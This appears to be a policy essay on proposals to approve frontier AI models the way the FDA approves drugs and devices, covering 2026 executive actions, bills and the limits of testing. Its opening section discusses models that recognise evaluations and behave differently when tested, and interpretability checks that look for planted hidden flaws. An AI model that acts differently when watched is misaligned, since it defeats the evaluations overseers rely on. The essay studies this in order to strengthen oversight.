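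Such a scan would help most with evaluation awareness. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but its internal activity could still reflect that recognition. Researchers who could identify that activity could suppress it and run the same tasks again. If serious misbehavior rose from one run in 10,000 to one in 100, they would know that the original result was misleading. If nothing changed, either the model's behavior didn't depend on recognizing the test or the researchers had suppressed the wrong activity. The scan would help less with the other conditions. For example, a general-purpose model still wouldn't have a stated use, and researchers still wouldn't know which tasks people will bring to it next year.

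Neel Nanda, who led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to hopes of this kind in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He mainly objects that current tools give an incomplete and error-prone picture. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, reproduces a network's activity only approximately, and the part it leaves out could contain something important. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there is none. This resembles the problem with clean test records, except that interpretability has no equivalent of the rule of three to turn a clean search into a bound.

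Nanda doesn't think testing from the outside is reliable enough either, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defense among several. That seems the better reading of the evidence so far. Inspecting a model's internals and testing its behavior are likely to fail for somewhat different reasons, so the two together provide stronger evidence than either alone, even if neither could support a claim of one in a million.

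In December 2026, the field is closer to Nanda's picture than to Amodei's goal. On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

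A regulator that demanded a full explanation of a frontier model today would therefore be asking for something no developer is known to have. It could instead ask for partial evidence from inside the model and judge that evidence by how well it performs, as the FDA wants to do with heatmaps. Amodei's essay describes a similar experiment, in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

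Researchers could measure an inspection method's sensitivity and specificity by testing it on enough models, some with planted flaws and some without. If both were 90% and one model in 100 had a dangerous hidden flaw, a clean inspection would lower the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.1%, which is useful but far from proof. This calculation assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Engineers usually make planted flaws definite enough to recognize, but flaws that arise by accident in training may be much harder to find.

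## Proposals to approve frontier models as the FDA approves medical products

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. For a while in May 2026, it looked as if the White House might introduce such a requirement. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on May 6 that the administration was studying an order that would require certain models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Officials were reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software.

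Members of Congress had already proposed compulsory review. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have required developers to have the Department of Energy test their most powerful models before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hassett's remark was more surprising because earlier in 2026 the White House had told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

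### An order that disclaimed licensing

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning. Sacks reportedly said people in the industry feared that voluntary review would become licensing.

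Trump signed a milder version on June 2. As Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains, agencies design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90 days. Under Section 3(c), the order can't be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order doesn't specify what happens to a developer that declines.

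Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the stated reason was an undisclosed security concern, which officials later narrowed to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut both models off for everyone. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first limit GPT-5.6 to organizations vetted by the government. It added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). GPT-5.6 went live on July 9.

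Many observers concluded that the country now had, in effect, a licensing system. Lee (2026) reaches this conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, as do the Center for American Progress on the left and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the right. An article in Just Security takes the contrary view and points out that the president couldn't have created a licensing requirement without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

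That is a good argument about what the order permits, but in June two leading developers could not offer their best models to the general public until officials were satisfied. This was in effect licensing without the usual protections for applicants. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, whereas a company that applies for 510(k) clearance knows which legal question the FDA will ask and can appeal the answer.

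The administration has since relied mostly on agreements. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that company leaders signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate that month for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

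### Drugs, devices and the problem of the predicate

Hassett compared frontier models to drugs, as do most people who cite the FDA as an example. Since 1962, companies have had to run clinical trials to test whether a new drug is effective as well as safe. Most AI-enabled devices don't face this requirement because they are authorized through 510(k) clearance. So a law for frontier models based on FDA rules could be very demanding or fairly undemanding, depending on whether it followed the rules for drugs or for 510(k) devices.

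Under the drug version, a regulator would want controlled trials, which need a defined use and a comparison group. To test for a single danger, it could give the model to some volunteers with no training in hacking, give others only a search engine, and have both groups attempt the same break-in on a practice network. If 5% succeed without the model and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 10%, the trial would need about 430 people in each group, according to the formula for outcome trials. A developer could afford that. But the trial would test only one danger in one version of the model. It wouldn't measure the risk of an agent attacking outside companies on its own initiative, because the victims of such an attack aren't in the trial.

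A developer seeking premarket approval for a frontier model would have to list the uses it wanted approved. Device law has no finding that a product is safe in general, so Congress would have to create one before a model could be approved without such a list.

Under the 510(k) version, the obvious predicate for a new model is the developer's previous one. OpenAI already has much of the evidence such an application would need. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew fewer than half as many serious flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, Astra is at least as safe as its predicate. But Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for hacking, and a reviewer would surely decide that this raises different questions of safety. The comparison should then fail, and Astra should go into the highest risk class. The 510(k) approach would therefore suit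 minor updates but not the releases that worry people most.

A lenient reviewer could make comparison with a predicate worse than useless. The danger with a chain of medical devices is that each is slightly less accurate than the last, but frontier models may become more dangerous as they improve. If each new model could be slightly better at hacking than its predicate, the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first even though every model had passed its comparison.

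Congress would also have to decide which models the first applicants could cite for comparison. Device makers could cite products on sale before the modern device law took effect in 1976. If Congress copied that rule, today's frontier models, which no regulator has approved, would become the standard for later ones.

The De Novo route's special controls, which bind every later product of the same type, are worth borrowing. For models that can hack, these controls might include monitoring, limits on internet access and staged release.

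### Three designs for an approval system

The earliest detailed proposal that draws on the FDA is *Safe Before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They propose that developers should have to prove a foundation model safe before it is approved, and that evaluations should continue throughout the model's life. Regulators would examine the critical evidence themselves, with help from independent evaluators who have access to the model and its components. Industry would pay for this through mandatory fees. Regulators would decide each application based on the results of these evaluations and audits. Letting evaluators inspect a model's components does not require the developer to explain what the evaluators find.

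Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, starts mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. The process would cover any model whose planned training uses more than a set amount of computation, and it has four stages:

1. Before training, the company applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how capable the model will become and shows that its security measures are in place.
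2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of release and the safety measures the company must maintain.

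The proposals differ most from the FDA's process in that they start oversight earlier. An unapproved X-ray program on a company's server harms nobody, but an unapproved frontier model could be stolen, or its developer could use it internally. One of Salvador's main worries is that companies will use models in-house without permission.

Approval under this scheme depends entirely on experiments. A regulator could add a requirement about a model's internals, but the company would still need an experiment to show that it had met the requirement. Salvador acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for them, so most of what the procedure needs has yet to be developed.

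Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
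| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Approval in advance | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model meets safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |

MONITOR is the closest of the three to the FDA's system, although the FDA's own staff review a manufacturer's evidence for most devices. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, whereas the FDA has no power to slow down a company's next product. As Hashim and colleagues describe the three proposals, evaluations would inform the government's decision under each, and none would require an explanation of how the model works internally.

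Much would depend on what developers must show about a model. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, since revised, came close to the FDA's test for devices, because it treated risk as adequately reduced when a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. That test suits devices because the patient who bears the risk also stands to benefit and can usually refuse, whereas a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would also harm people who had never used it. The regulator would also have to weigh benefits it can partly measure against a small probability of catastrophe that it can hardly estimate from test results.

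### Where the comparison fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines how well approval regulation would suit frontier models. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a government license depends at least partly on experiments the company has to perform. They identify four weak points in copying this system simplistically for frontier models.

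The product is hard to define. A regulator could approve the trained model, the chatbot built on it, or a customer's agent with its own tools and instructions, and these can behave quite differently. The possible harms are also so uncertain that nobody can give them credible probabilities, whereas a drug reviewer usually knows which kinds of injury to look for. Risks may spread from one place to another, so a trial that follows individual users would miss some of them. Several companies may also share the work of developing, adapting and deploying a model. The FDA already faces this problem with devices built on foundation models that the device makers can't inspect.

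Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what a regulator should do if a dangerous model is developed before those tests exist.

### The objections of 2026

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that such delays lead to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving harmful products but seldom for holding back useful ones, so they tend to be too cautious. Delaying a frontier model could slow progress in every field that would have used it.

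The point about incentives is strong. But the essay also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current, and the drug figure covers everything from discovery onward, including research that no regulator required. The FDA's median time for a 510(k) review of an AI-enabled device is 134 days, and the June order allows 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that even a voluntary 90-day wait would be a real drawback, but they think it is worthwhile because a government with no settled process will improvise after a disaster and probably overreach.

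*Out of Control* also argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint, in which the government decides in advance what people may publish. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. A statute could reduce this danger by limiting the regulator to testing for abilities that have little to do with opinions, such as breaking into computers. This protection would be weaker if the regulator also tested for persuasion or misinformation. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model.

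**Political misuse.** The Fable episode gave this objection a concrete example. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been less frightened by the model than angry with Anthropic, which had resisted some military uses of its products. That is a guess about motives, but secrecy makes it hard to refute. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI because it would invite favoritism and retaliation, but says the current practice may be worse. A formal agency has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that the government had presented only verbally.

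Londoño is in effect arguing for a statute, and its details would matter. Under one draft of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would choose the head of the new office without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

**There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe.** Londoño complains that nobody outside the process knows what made Fable too dangerous to release or what made it safe enough to return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in a blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet.

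Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) replies that a regulator can already set a threshold for hacking ability, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, even though tests for other dangers remain in dispute. The article therefore proposes making the order's voluntary review compulsory.

This is right about measurement, but a regulator that sets a threshold for ability still has to decide what to do with a model that crosses it. Whether OpenAI was right to release Astra with safeguards depends on how well the safeguards hold and how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and the evidence on both is much weaker. The June order's test is also classified, which stops developers from training a model to pass it but prevents outsiders from judging the standard. The FDA instead publishes its special controls and protects the test by asking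 companies to keep the test cases away from their engineers.

### Reviewers, secrets and fees

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed 40 evaluations. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to a brief from the America First Policy Institute that Federal News Network cites. The institute recommends funding of $50 million to $100 million a year.

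Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a regulator that took 30 days to review each model would have two under review at a time, on average. It would have about nine if it matched the FDA's median review time for a 510(k), and about 23 if it matched the median for premarket approval, which is 349 days. With 23 open reviews, CAISI would have little more than one employee for each and nobody left to develop the missing tests.

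Money alone wouldn't solve this staffing problem. The FDA is far larger, yet it lost many of the AI scientists in one key unit in early 2025. Developers also want to hire the people who can judge a frontier model's tests. The verification organizations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills could add reviewers, but they would compete for the same experts. If developers also chose and paid these organizations, the organizations would have a reason to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so the supply and independence of auditors matter even before a statute passes.

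The FDA's confidentiality protections are easier to apply to frontier models. FDA reviewers see trade secrets, such as the performance goals for ContaCT, and companies submit them because the law keeps them confidential. A frontier regulator would need similar legal protection and much better security, because a leaked model is more dangerous than a leaked test plan. For this reason, Salvador wants strict controls on the regulator's staff and information. The June order left such matters unsettled, and Arnold & Porter point out that developers didn't know whether public-records law could expose what they shared.

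Because of secrecy at the FDA, hospitals often can't see how a device was tested. The public sees even less about frontier models. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

Fees could pay for much of the work. Congress let the FDA charge device makers for reviews in 2002, and in fiscal year 2026 the standard fee was roughly $26,000 for a 510(k) and $579,000 for a premarket approval application. If the government reviewed 24 frontier models a year, the higher fee would raise about $14 million, far less than CAISI's supporters say it needs. Raising $100 million would take a fee of about $4.2 million per model. According to Salvador, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train by 2024, so that fee would add at most about 4%. It would burden smaller developers more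 if the law covered them, which is one argument for a high threshold for coverage. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Fees also give the companies that pay them some influence. The FDA negotiates review-time targets with the device industry, which has thousands of members with differing interests. A frontier regulator would depend on a handful of developers, and losing one could cause a budget shortfall. The mandatory fees that Stein and Dunlop propose would at least prevent a developer from withholding payment after an unwelcome decision.
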